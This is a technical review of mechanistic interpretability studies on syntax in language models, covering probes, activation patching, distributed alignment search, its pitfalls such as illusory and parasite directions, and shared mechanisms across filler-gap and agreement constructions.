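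The match was poorer for action nominals. Some languages mark the participants in an action nominal as in a full clause, and others mark them as in an ordinary noun phrase, like English "John's" and "of the city". Languages also differ in whether the verb of an embedded clause keeps its normal form or takes a reduced one. Models did well when noun-like marking was combined with reduced verbs (89.7% on the tests of action nominals), but no natural language in the sample has this combination, so ease of learning alone does not explain which combinations exist. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest that languages also use action nominals for different purposes, which their experiment could not capture because all 96 corpora expressed the same meanings. Those meanings came from English text, which may have favored the noun-like marking that English uses.

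## Intervening on a model's internal states

Training a model on altered text can show which sentences a preference depends on, but not how the trained network computes it. To study the computation, researchers examine the vectors inside the model and must separate the information a vector contains from the information the model uses. The vector at "keys" may contain both the word's grammatical number and its first letter. A probe might detect either, but only the number should affect the choice between "is" and "are".

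### Information that a probe can read

If probes find the grammatical knowledge that models use, models whose probes score well should also do well on tests of grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. One of their three probes transforms the vectors so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree. This probe's score is the share of links it gets right.

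Agarwal and colleagues compared these scores with accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs. An extra ten percentage points of tree accuracy was associated with only 1.3 more points on BLiMP, and the relationship was not significant (p = 0.117). The other two probes did not predict BLiMP accuracy either. Among the 13 areas of grammar, only agreement between pronouns such as "himself" and their antecedents gave a significant result. The researchers distrust even this result, because a control probe trained on similarity of word meaning, not syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms.

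They also checked whether the probe found the individual link relevant to each minimal pair. To choose the right verb in "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", for example, a model should need the link between "guests" and "donate". On three of four difficult test sets, the probe's success in finding the relevant link matched the model's success on the minimal pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about what we would expect if the two were unrelated.

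This negative result shows that a good probing score is poor evidence of good grammatical behavior. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it also preempts the question of whether models use what the probes find, but that goes too far. The models' overall BLiMP scores differ by only about ten points, which leaves little variation to predict, and a comparison between models cannot show what any one of them uses. To find that out, an experimenter has to change something inside the model.

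### Redirecting attention heads

Earlier researchers identified four attention heads in GPT-2 small that seem to track grammar, in that they tend to attend from a verb to its subject. In October 2026, Timkey and Linzen, in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether these heads determine which noun the model treats as the subject. They used sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", where "amused" suits the woman and "dusty" suits the window. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "window".

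They measured the result on a scale from 0, where the model treats the sentence like "The window is", to 1, where it treats the sentence like "The woman is". The intervention lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72. If the four heads controlled the interpretation, the average should have fallen below 0.5.

Timkey and Linzen also compared these heads with random sets of four other heads. When they measured the effect on the chosen word pairs, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, too many to conclude that the subject-verb heads have an unusually large effect. When they measured changes across the whole vocabulary, this fell to 3.5%, below their 5% threshold.

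The most likely explanation is redundancy. The intervention changes only four of the model's 144 heads, and only at the verb, so information about the subject can still arrive by other routes. Timkey and Linzen also suggest that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. Their 48 sentences all have the same structure and test which noun the model describes rather than whether it picks "is" or "are", so the heads could still contribute more to agreement itself.

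### Activation patching on an agreement pair

Activation patching starts from the information and not from a particular head. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use pairs like this one, in which both openings are grammatical but call for different verbs:

- Base: The author near the senators → is
- Source: The authors near the senators → are

A patching experiment on this pair has three steps:

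1. Run the model on the source and save the residual-stream vector at "authors" after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base up to the same layer, replace the vector at "author" with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those from an ordinary run on the base.

If the model now favors "are", the vector carried information about number that later layers used. The attractor "senators" is plural in both sentences, so it can't have caused the change.

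Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the information moves. In the first layers, the patch should work at "author". It stops working there once attention heads have copied the grammatical number elsewhere, and by the last layer it can work only at "senators", where the model predicts the verb. Since every layer gets its input from the residual stream, the information must be somewhere in the stream at each layer.

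Patching a whole vector, however, can transfer more than the property being studied. If the source were "The teachers near the senators", the saved vector would carry the meaning of "teachers" as well as its number. To isolate number, researchers need to replace only part of the vector.

### Patching along one direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for that part. In its one-dimensional form, it learns a single direction **a**, a vector of length 1, and replaces only the component of the base vector **b** that lies along it with the corresponding component of the source vector **s**:

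patched vector = b + (s·a − b·a) a

The dot product b·a measures how far **b** extends along **a**. In GPT-2 small these vectors have 768 numbers each, but two are enough for an example. Let b = (1, 2), s = (4, 0) and a = (0.8, 0.6). Then:

- b·a = 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.0
- s·a = 4 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 3.2
- patched vector = (1, 2) + 1.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.96, 2.72)

The patch changes both numbers in the vector, but it moves the vector only along **a**. The component along **a** rises from 2.0 to 3.2, matching the source's, while the component along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8) stays at 1.0. If **a** were the model's direction for grammatical number, the patch would make "author" plural and leave the rest of its vector unchanged.

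To find **a**, researchers start from a random direction and apply the patch to many pairs of sentences. After each batch they adjust **a** so that the source's verb becomes more probable. They freeze the model's parameters, so only **a** changes. DAS minimizes the sum of −log p\*(source verb) over the training pairs, where p\* is the probability after the patch. Other versions of DAS replace several dimensions at once.

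### The odds score

Arora and colleagues measure the effect of a patch with a log odds ratio:

odds score = ln [ p(original) / p(swapped-in) × p\*(swapped-in) / p\*(original) ]

For the pair above, the original word is "is" and the swapped-in word is "are". The first fraction gives the odds of "is" before the patch, and the second gives the odds of "are" after it. If the odds are 8 to 1 for "is" before the patch and 3 to 1 for "are" afterwards, the score is ln(8 × 3) = ln 24, or about 3.2. A patch with no effect scores 0.

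The score can be positive even when the model's prediction has not changed. If the patch reduces the odds for "is" from 8:1 to 2:1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4, but the model still gives "is" the higher probability. Many studies therefore replace or supplement the score with interchange accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the model gives the answer expected from the swap.

### CausalGym

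By 2024, researchers had several methods for choosing a direction but mostly tested each on its own small dataset. CausalGym was an early attempt to compare these methods on a broad range of grammatical tasks, 29 in all, with 28 adapted from SyntaxGym's test suites. Each task has a template that generates many pairs of grammatical openings, such as the author pair above. Arora and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 400 examples per task to choose directions and 100 others to evaluate them.

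For each layer, they took the result from the position in the sentence where the patch worked best, then averaged these results over the layers. The table gives these averages for the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Odds score | Score after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | trains it to change the prediction | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | trains it to classify the vectors | 3.66 | 4.24 |
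| Difference in means | subtracts one class average from the other | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | finds two clusters without using labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis | finds the direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | adjusts the class averages for shared variation | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | none | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has by far the largest effect. Its average of 10.74 means the patch typically changed the odds by a factor of about 46,000. But DAS is the only method whose training rewards a change in the prediction, so a high score may reflect what it can force a model to do.

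The last column addresses this with a control borrowed from research on probes. Arora and colleagues kept the sentences but replaced the two expected words with arbitrary ones. In a gender agreement task, for instance, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". No model has learned to continue sentences about men with "dog" and sentences about women with "give", so any success must come from training the direction. Once the researchers subtracted the control score, the advantage of DAS disappeared, and the linear probe did better in every model with 160 million or more parameters. DAS even found effects in a model that had been initialized but not trained.

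The good results for linear probes in CausalGym are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues because the probes were used for different tasks. In CausalGym, a linear probe finds a direction that separates two values of one feature, such as singular and plural, and the experimenter then tests that direction by patching. Agarwal and colleagues used tree probes to recover all the links in a sentence, without changing the model's vectors.

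CausalGym also mapped how information moves through the models. One task compares "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any", with the same sentence beginning with "The", which calls for "some". In the 1-billion-parameter model, the effect of "no" moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Copies of the model saved during training showed that this route developed in stages. At first, the information went directly to the end of the sentence, then "has" became important at around step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000. Information also moved in several steps in a filler-gap task. The models are small by today's standards, but later studies have continued to use the odds score.

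### The dispute over illusory directions

The control labels show that training can produce an effect where the model has no corresponding mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out one way in which this can happen. They use a tiny network that outputs whatever number x it receives:

- The network computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x).
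- It then computes its output as 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third.

The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along a = (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between the axes of the first two values, changes the base vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the patch did not change the third value, which carries the signal. This happens because the disconnected first value differs between the two inputs, and patching along a transfers part of that difference to the dormant second value.

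Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Their test sentences mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should predict "Mary", the name that is not repeated. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which of the two names came first, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers trained one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would leave no preference, and how often it flipped the model's prediction.

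| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: trained direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

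In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the vector that cannot influence the output in an ordinary run, and patching the whole vector had no useful effect. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's parameters with random numbers. All three patches worked in the residual stream, which the researchers consider safer because no information at that position can bypass it.

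Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of DAS's developers, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that useful directions will often have a component that later computation ignores, because the states a network produces need not match what its next step reads. Their example is the third value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they removed its disconnected part and patched from 1 to 5, the output was only 1.8, so the test would reject a good direction.

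That calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5. The supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, because only one direction in this tiny network affects the output. Both directions pass the test, so the example cannot show that the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden values swaps the directions' roles. The GPT-2 results are much better evidence, because the same tests came out differently for the MLP and the residual stream.

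Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2% interchange accuracy as a failure to find anything. They point out that a measure based on log odds can show a large effect when behavior hardly changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its advantage has shrunk by about half, but the model still predicts it. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components may contribute to the same behavior, so one that moves the preference halfway can matter even if it never flips the prediction on its own.

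A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is easier to criticize. They trained directions to change facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, using one pair of facts for each direction. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may only make the model return the source's answer for that pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others, as Makelov and colleagues had done in the experiment with names.

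The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reached 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also found that no single attention head in layer 8 was enough, and that the two most important heads together reached less than 20%. If models often spread information this widely, changing a few heads should produce weak results, like those of Timkey and Linzen.

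### Making gender control verb number

A disconnected part is not necessary for a misleading result. In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, in *Parasite Features*, deliberately looked for a rule that English does not have. They trained an intervention as if masculine subjects took singular verbs and feminine subjects took plural ones:

- The man next to the counter → is
- The woman next to the counter → are

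All the subjects were singular, so a competent model should predict "is" in both cases. But in Pythia 1B, the trained intervention made the verb's number depend on the subject's gender.

It could do this because the model has a direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another that affects whether the verb is singular or plural. A patch can link the two, so that a difference in gender pushes the vector toward the plural. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the first direction separates the two groups of sentences clearly enough and moving far enough along the second direction changes the output.

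The result depends on the type of map. With a one-dimensional patch along a unit direction, at most half of the difference in gender can carry over to a perpendicular number direction, as in the tiny network, where a difference of 4 became a shift of 2. A general linear map can stretch the vectors and so amplify the shift. The researchers used a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. Ordinary DAS also had some effect but was much less consistent across layers. The researchers also proved a version of their result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

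To distinguish a parasite from a real feature, Sutter and colleagues moved vectors to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the prediction changed. For the invented rule, the direction that separated men from women was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb. For ordinary number agreement, where the odds score reached 4.3, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

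Nobody would propose the gender rule as a theory of English, so finding it is harmless by itself, but a second case is more worrying. Other researchers had suggested that models add two-digit numbers using an internal variable for carrying the one, and the same kind of map appeared to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model barely needed them, although it might have compensated for their loss.

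Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, a condition they describe only informally. For gender and number, knowledge of English is enough to decide whether the condition holds. Researchers looking for a mechanism that nobody has described lack such knowledge, so they need evidence such as the map of predictions or the removal test.

### Maps with no restrictions

More flexible maps make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map between a network and a proposed algorithm can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that every possible output can come from some internal state. A complicated enough function can then pair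 up the states so that every swap gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

They tested this on the task of predicting the name that is not repeated, using an algorithm with one internal variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy was 100% even in randomly initialized Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so their results still differed between a model that had learned the task and one that had not.

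The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. The map may be impossible to learn from a limited sample, and it may fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Testing on new data therefore helps, but testing on more sentences of the same kind is not enough, because their experiments already measured accuracy on held-out examples.

A simple reply is to allow only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. Some small recurrent networks do, so the restriction relies on an assumption about language models that could be wrong. The gender experiment also shows that linearity alone does not prevent spurious results.

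### States outside the normal range

A patch combines parts of two vectors, and the model may never produce that combination by itself. Suppose all normal states lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exhaustive patching of coordinates produces such outside states for almost any shape of the normal region. They also found these states in practice with three common methods, including a version of DAS.

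Leaving the normal range is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. It is harmful if it activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units becomes active only if the first two numbers of a state add up to more than the last two. The normal states are:

| Class | States | First two minus last two |
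|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 and −2 |

The unit is therefore inactive for every normal input. Researchers commonly turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the same calculation gives +0.5. The unit now switches on, and it alone makes the network answer A. The intervention gives the expected result, but it does so through a unit that the network never uses for real members of A.

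Such a change can also go unnoticed. In an extended version of the example, the patched state gives the expected answer in some contexts, but in others it gives a third answer, C, which the network would not normally give there. Researchers cannot test every possible context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing patched states in varied contexts and reporting how far they diverge from normal ones.

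Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to the intervention's training that pulls each patched state toward the average of normal states with the desired values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to normal ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In artificial tasks, it improved results on classes left out of training. Across those tasks, interventions that moved states further from the normal range generally transferred less well. The penalty makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out. They remain optimistic about causal methods and think that large, varied test sets will be enough for many practical purposes.

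Experimenters can also use minimal pairs to check a patch. After editing the model's vector for "The author near the senators" to make the subject plural, they can compare it with the vector the model produces for "The authors near the senators". If the two are far apart in ways that affect later layers, the patch has changed something other than the number.

### What a convincing study must show

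None of these objections rules out interventions as evidence, but they mean that a high score is only a starting point. To support a claim that a model uses some direction to choose the number of a verb, a study should show the following:

- The direction works on sentences unlike those it was trained on, with new nouns, new verbs and different material between subject and verb.
- The effect is much larger than with arbitrary labels, random directions or an untrained model of the same design.
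- The predictions flip, and the odds do not merely shift. If they only shift, the researchers should show which other components share the work.
- The direction that separates singular from plural subjects is also the one that changes the verb. Removing parts that later layers ignore should not destroy the effect, and patching the whole vector should work too.
- The patched states stay close to normal ones, or the differences have no effect on later computation.
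- The map is no more flexible than the hypothesis requires, and the researchers report what happens with simpler and more complex maps.
- Removing the direction makes agreement worse, while removing a random one does not.

The last test is the hardest to interpret when it fails, because if agreement survives, the direction may be spurious or the model may have a second source of the same information. Researchers can distinguish these cases by removing several candidate sources together and checking whether agreement breaks down.

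## Whether constructions and languages share mechanisms

Questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalized sentences look different, but all have a displaced phrase and a gap, and many linguistic theories since the 1970s have attributed them to one underlying mechanism. Each construction also has its own peculiarities, so speakers might instead learn a separate pattern for each. It is hard to decide between these accounts using acceptability judgments, because both can predict the same judgments. If researchers find a direction that a language model uses to predict the gap in "I know who the man liked __", they can try the same direction on "It was the boy that the man liked __", or on a question in Italian.

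"The same mechanism" can mean the same direction in the residual stream, the same set of attention heads, or the same circuit (the whole chain of components leading from the filler to the prediction). Two constructions can share one of these without sharing the others. For example, different heads may write the same information into the stream, or a single head may carry different information in different sentences.

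### Seven English constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for directions shared across constructions, mainly in Pythia 1.4B. For each construction, the table gives a pair of sentence openings with the expected next word, and how often they found the construction in 16,622 web sentences.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Count |
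|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked → . | I know that the man liked → him | 308, with the next row |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked → . | I wonder if the man liked → him | |
| Direct question | Who did the man like → ? | Did the man like → him | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him | 504 |
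| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → . | It was clear that the man liked → the boy | 20 |
| Pseudocleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → . | Actually, the man liked → the boy | 6 |

They used DAS to learn a direction for each layer and token position, covering the positions from the filler to the verb. In one experiment, they trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. In another, they trained on a single construction and tested on all the others. They report each position's highest odds score across layers.

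The study's first control was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance ("The boy that the man liked is"). The second contrasted verbs such as "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs such as "liked", which need an object. The expected next words in the second control are a full stop and "him", as in many of the filler-gap sentences, so a direction that merely made full stops more likely would have transferred to it too. Transfer to a new filler-gap construction was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position in one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences. Results for Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B were similar.

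These controls are good evidence that the constructions share something more abstract than a preference for certain next words. But the direction was also sensitive to whether the filler was living ("who", "the boy") or nonliving ("what", "the chair"), a distinction that has no role in standard accounts of filler-gap dependencies. Half of the templates had living fillers and half had nonliving ones. The scores below are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

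| Test sentences | Odds score at the filler | Odds score at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in the training set, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction in the training set, other animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| New construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Switching from living to nonliving fillers within a familiar construction reduced the effect more than switching to a new construction. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the lexical boost in psycholinguistics, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if some of its words are repeated. The comparison is apt because, besides animacy, the two sets of sentences differ in the question word ("who" or "what"), in their verbs ("liked" or "built") and in the expected object ("him" or "it"). The model may therefore be responding to particular words more than to whether the filler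 is alive.

### Sources, sinks and clause boundaries

Transfer was stronger between some constructions than others. Boguraev and colleagues summarized the pattern as a network with an arrow from each construction to every other, weighted by how well the first construction's direction worked on the second. They then removed arrows below a threshold and raised the threshold step by step. A construction that keeps many outgoing arrows is a source, and one that keeps many incoming arrows is a sink.

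Rarer constructions tended to be sinks, and pseudoclefts in particular received strong transfer. More frequent constructions tended to be sources, but that relationship was weak. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model encounters common constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, then relies on those mechanisms for similar but rarer constructions.

Two constructions do not fit the pattern of transfer from frequent constructions to rare ones. Topicalization is rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most frequent but transferred poorly to the rest. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to dissimilarity, since topicalization has no question word and relative clauses are attached to a noun. Transfer was indeed stronger between constructions with similar properties, and the effect of what the construction is attached to held at every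 position in all three models. Even so, seven constructions with five different frequencies are a small sample for testing a theory that needs special explanations for two of them. Shared words may also contribute to transfer. Pseudoclefts and embedded questions with "know" both contrast "who" with "that", so a direction learned from one might work on the other partly because it separates those two words.

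The last experiment tested whether directions learned from one-clause sentences work in longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", as expected, because a left-to-right model cannot yet tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The effect dropped at "said" and then gradually recovered, until it was clearly above the controls at "liked". Boguraev and colleagues summarize this as weak transfer across clauses. The recovery at the final verb suggests, more specifically, that the model may predict the gap in a similar way in both cases but store the filler differently until it reaches the right verb. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) extends the method to gaps in coordinated phrases, where the shared mechanism also applies to varying degrees.

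### Attention heads that several constructions use

Researchers cannot tell from a direction in the residual stream which components put the information there. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) therefore patched individual attention heads and MLP blocks, mostly in Pythia 1B. They used the same seven filler-gap constructions with a more varied vocabulary, and added eight environments for negative polarity items. As a control, they used sentences that require retrieving the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

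The same route appeared in all seven filler-gap constructions. MLP blocks in the early layers process the filler, a few heads in the middle layers carry the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. Of the model's 128 heads, the same three stood out in every construction, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. They also had high scores on 20 real sentences with embedded questions. The constructions shared a mechanism in larger Pythia models and in two Gemma 3 models too, though in different layers.

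Results for polarity items were less uniform. "Any" is acceptable after "no student", in a clause that begins with "if" and after a superlative such as "the fastest kid that", and one influential theory attributes all such cases to a single logical property. Kumon and Yanaka found no single mechanism corresponding to that property. Information about "no" reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers than information about the other environments did, and the heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores differed between conditionals and superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the model must combine syntax with the differing meanings of these words.

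The contrast between the two phenomena may be partly due to the test sentences. All seven filler-gap templates place the filler near the beginning and finish with a short subject and a verb. The polarity templates vary more. For example, one changes "the" to "no" at the start of a sentence, and another changes "know that" to "wonder whether". A fairer comparison would use filler-gap sentences as varied as the polarity sentences. Kumon and Yanaka also compare the patterns of scores without a statistical measure of similarity.

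### Amplifying the heads

If the three heads help with filler-gap dependencies in general, strengthening them should improve performance on other tests. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and measured accuracy on BLiMP, using only pairs whose two sentences have the same number of tokens. Accuracy rose steadily as the factor increased on most filler-gap sets where it was not already near the maximum. These included sets with gaps in subject position or after a preposition, although they had identified the heads using only object gaps.

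Accuracy also rose on islands, reflexive pronouns, quantifiers and polarity items. On subject-verb agreement, it rose only where a phrase or clause separated the subject from its verb. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the heads may capture hierarchical dependencies in general. If so, "filler-gap mechanism" is too narrow a name for them, and the finding that seven constructions use the same heads is less specific to those constructions, since unrelated ones may use them too.

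The experiment varied only the strength of these three heads, so it does not show whether amplifying three others would have helped as much. That comparison matters because Timkey and Linzen found that random sets of heads sometimes had larger effects than the heads thought to track subjects. Kumon and Yanaka also amplified the corresponding heads in an instruction-trained Gemma 3 model and tested it on HANS, a set of inference problems on which shallow word matching fails. The model initially did barely better than guessing, which would give about 50% accuracy, and amplification raised its accuracy only slightly, from 52.3% to 54.9%.

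### Directions that fail on new words

The English study by Boguraev and colleagues tested new constructions but reused many of the same words. Kumon and Yanaka tested DAS more strictly by training directions on one vocabulary and testing them on entirely new words in a different template. The directions did not generalize well, while activation patching gave nearly the same pattern on both sets of sentences. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that DAS had overfitted to its training sentences and that patching is more faithful to what the model does.

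The test was harder for DAS than for patching, however. Patching involves no training, so it cannot overfit, and its success shows only that the same components matter whatever the vocabulary. DAS applies a direction learned from old words to new ones, which also tests whether the components encode the filler in the same way for both.

The failure has at least two possible explanations. The training set may have been too small to find a general direction, since it had 200 examples per construction before the researchers doubled it by swapping the sentences in each pair. Alternatively, the model may have no single direction that works for all fillers. Training on a much wider vocabulary would help distinguish these explanations. The animacy effect in the earlier study makes the second plausible, since changing the words weakened transfer there too. DAS agreed better with patching when Kumon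 and Yanaka applied it to individual heads, but the scores still fell on new words.

### Gradual learning or discrete stages

Arora and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia 1B from different points in training and concluded that the model learns these routes in discrete stages. They used long filler-gap sentences, such as "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of __". By step 2,000, the information passed through the filler, the next "the" and the last word before the gap. The main verb became part of the route only after step 10,000.

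Kumon and Yanaka describe gradual learning, with odds scores that rose steadily at each checkpoint, and faster in the early layers than in the later ones. Scores in the residual stream were close to their final values by step 4,000 for embedded questions, but were still below them at step 10,000 for pseudoclefts. Kumon and Yanaka attribute this difference to frequency and say that embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudoclefts. However, the counts they cite (308 and 6) give a ratio of about 51, and 15 is the ratio of embedded questions to ordinary clefts. The larger ratio makes frequency a more plausible cause, but comparing two constructions is not enough to establish it.

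These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues looked at which positions in the sentence were important, and a new position can become important while the overall effect grows smoothly. They also used DAS and a different kind of sentence. The two studies can't settle how abrupt the changes are, because Kumon and Yanaka had only six checkpoints, with none between steps 4,000 and 10,000, so a sudden change in that interval would look the same as a gradual one.

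The checkpoints also begin late by human standards. Each Pythia step covers about two million tokens, so the model had already processed about two billion by step 1,000.

### A model trained on 100 million words

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a model trained on much less text, the BabyLM corpus of about 100 million words. The model has the same design as the smallest GPT-2. They applied DAS to 19 checkpoints from the first pass through the corpus, using direct questions ("What did the student read?") and topicalization ("The book, the student read"), which is almost absent from speech to children.

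The odds score for questions was about 0.8 after one million tokens, about 3 after ten million, over 8 after about 50 million and 10.6 after 100 million. Transfer between the two constructions grew over the same period. Children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months, long before they have heard that much language.

The table gives the scores after 100 million tokens.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
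|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

A direction worked best on the construction it came from, but much of its effect carried over to the other construction. Directions also transferred better, by about 0.7 on average, when the fillers matched in animacy. Desai and Nair conclude that the model has a shared representation that remains sensitive to particular constructions and words.

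Desai and Nair had expected questions, the common construction, to help with topicalization, the rare one, in line with the idea of sources and sinks. Instead, transfer was stronger from topicalization to questions than the reverse. Questions give higher scores in general, but the difference remains when each score is divided by the score of the target construction's own direction. By this measure, a direction learned from topicalization achieved 74% on questions, whereas a direction learned from questions achieved 63% on topicalization. Desai and Nair suggest that because questions are common, the model develops a specialized mechanism for them, but has to rely on a more general one for topicalization.

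It is unclear whether the asymmetry lasts. The developers trained the model for nine more passes through the same text. According to the paper's main text and appendix, transfer became about equally strong in both directions during this training, but according to the caption of the relevant figure, the asymmetry persisted and slightly increased.

The absolute scores also call for caution. Desai and Nair call scores above 8 strong, but they base this on CausalGym's Pythia results before the correction for arbitrary labels, which greatly lowered the DAS scores. The low scores early in training are somewhat reassuring because they show that DAS could not force a large effect on a model that had learned very little, but DAS may have more to exploit in a more capable model. The high score for topicalization is surprising, given how rarely the model encountered the construction and how often similar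 models have failed behavioral tests of it. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation could contribute, since a question mark or full stop signals the gap in all their sentences.

### Agreement and individual units

Syntactic phenomena could also share individual units, the separate numbers that make up a model's vectors. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they split a set in half, the units they found with each half overlapped by 63% to 95%.

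Different kinds of agreement shared more units with one another than with other phenomena. The units for test sets on agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") overlapped by 69% on average, and those for sets on subject-verb agreement by 40%. Overlap between different kinds of agreement was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. Most other categories in BLiMP showed much smaller differences. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 sets, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues take as evidence against units that process syntax in general.

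Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 to 0.8 in DeepSeek's model. This experiment shows that units matter for the phenomenon used to select them, but not that the units two phenomena share are the ones that matter for both. The researchers also replaced nouns or verbs to change the meaning without breaking any grammatical rule. The units that responded to these changes still overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement.

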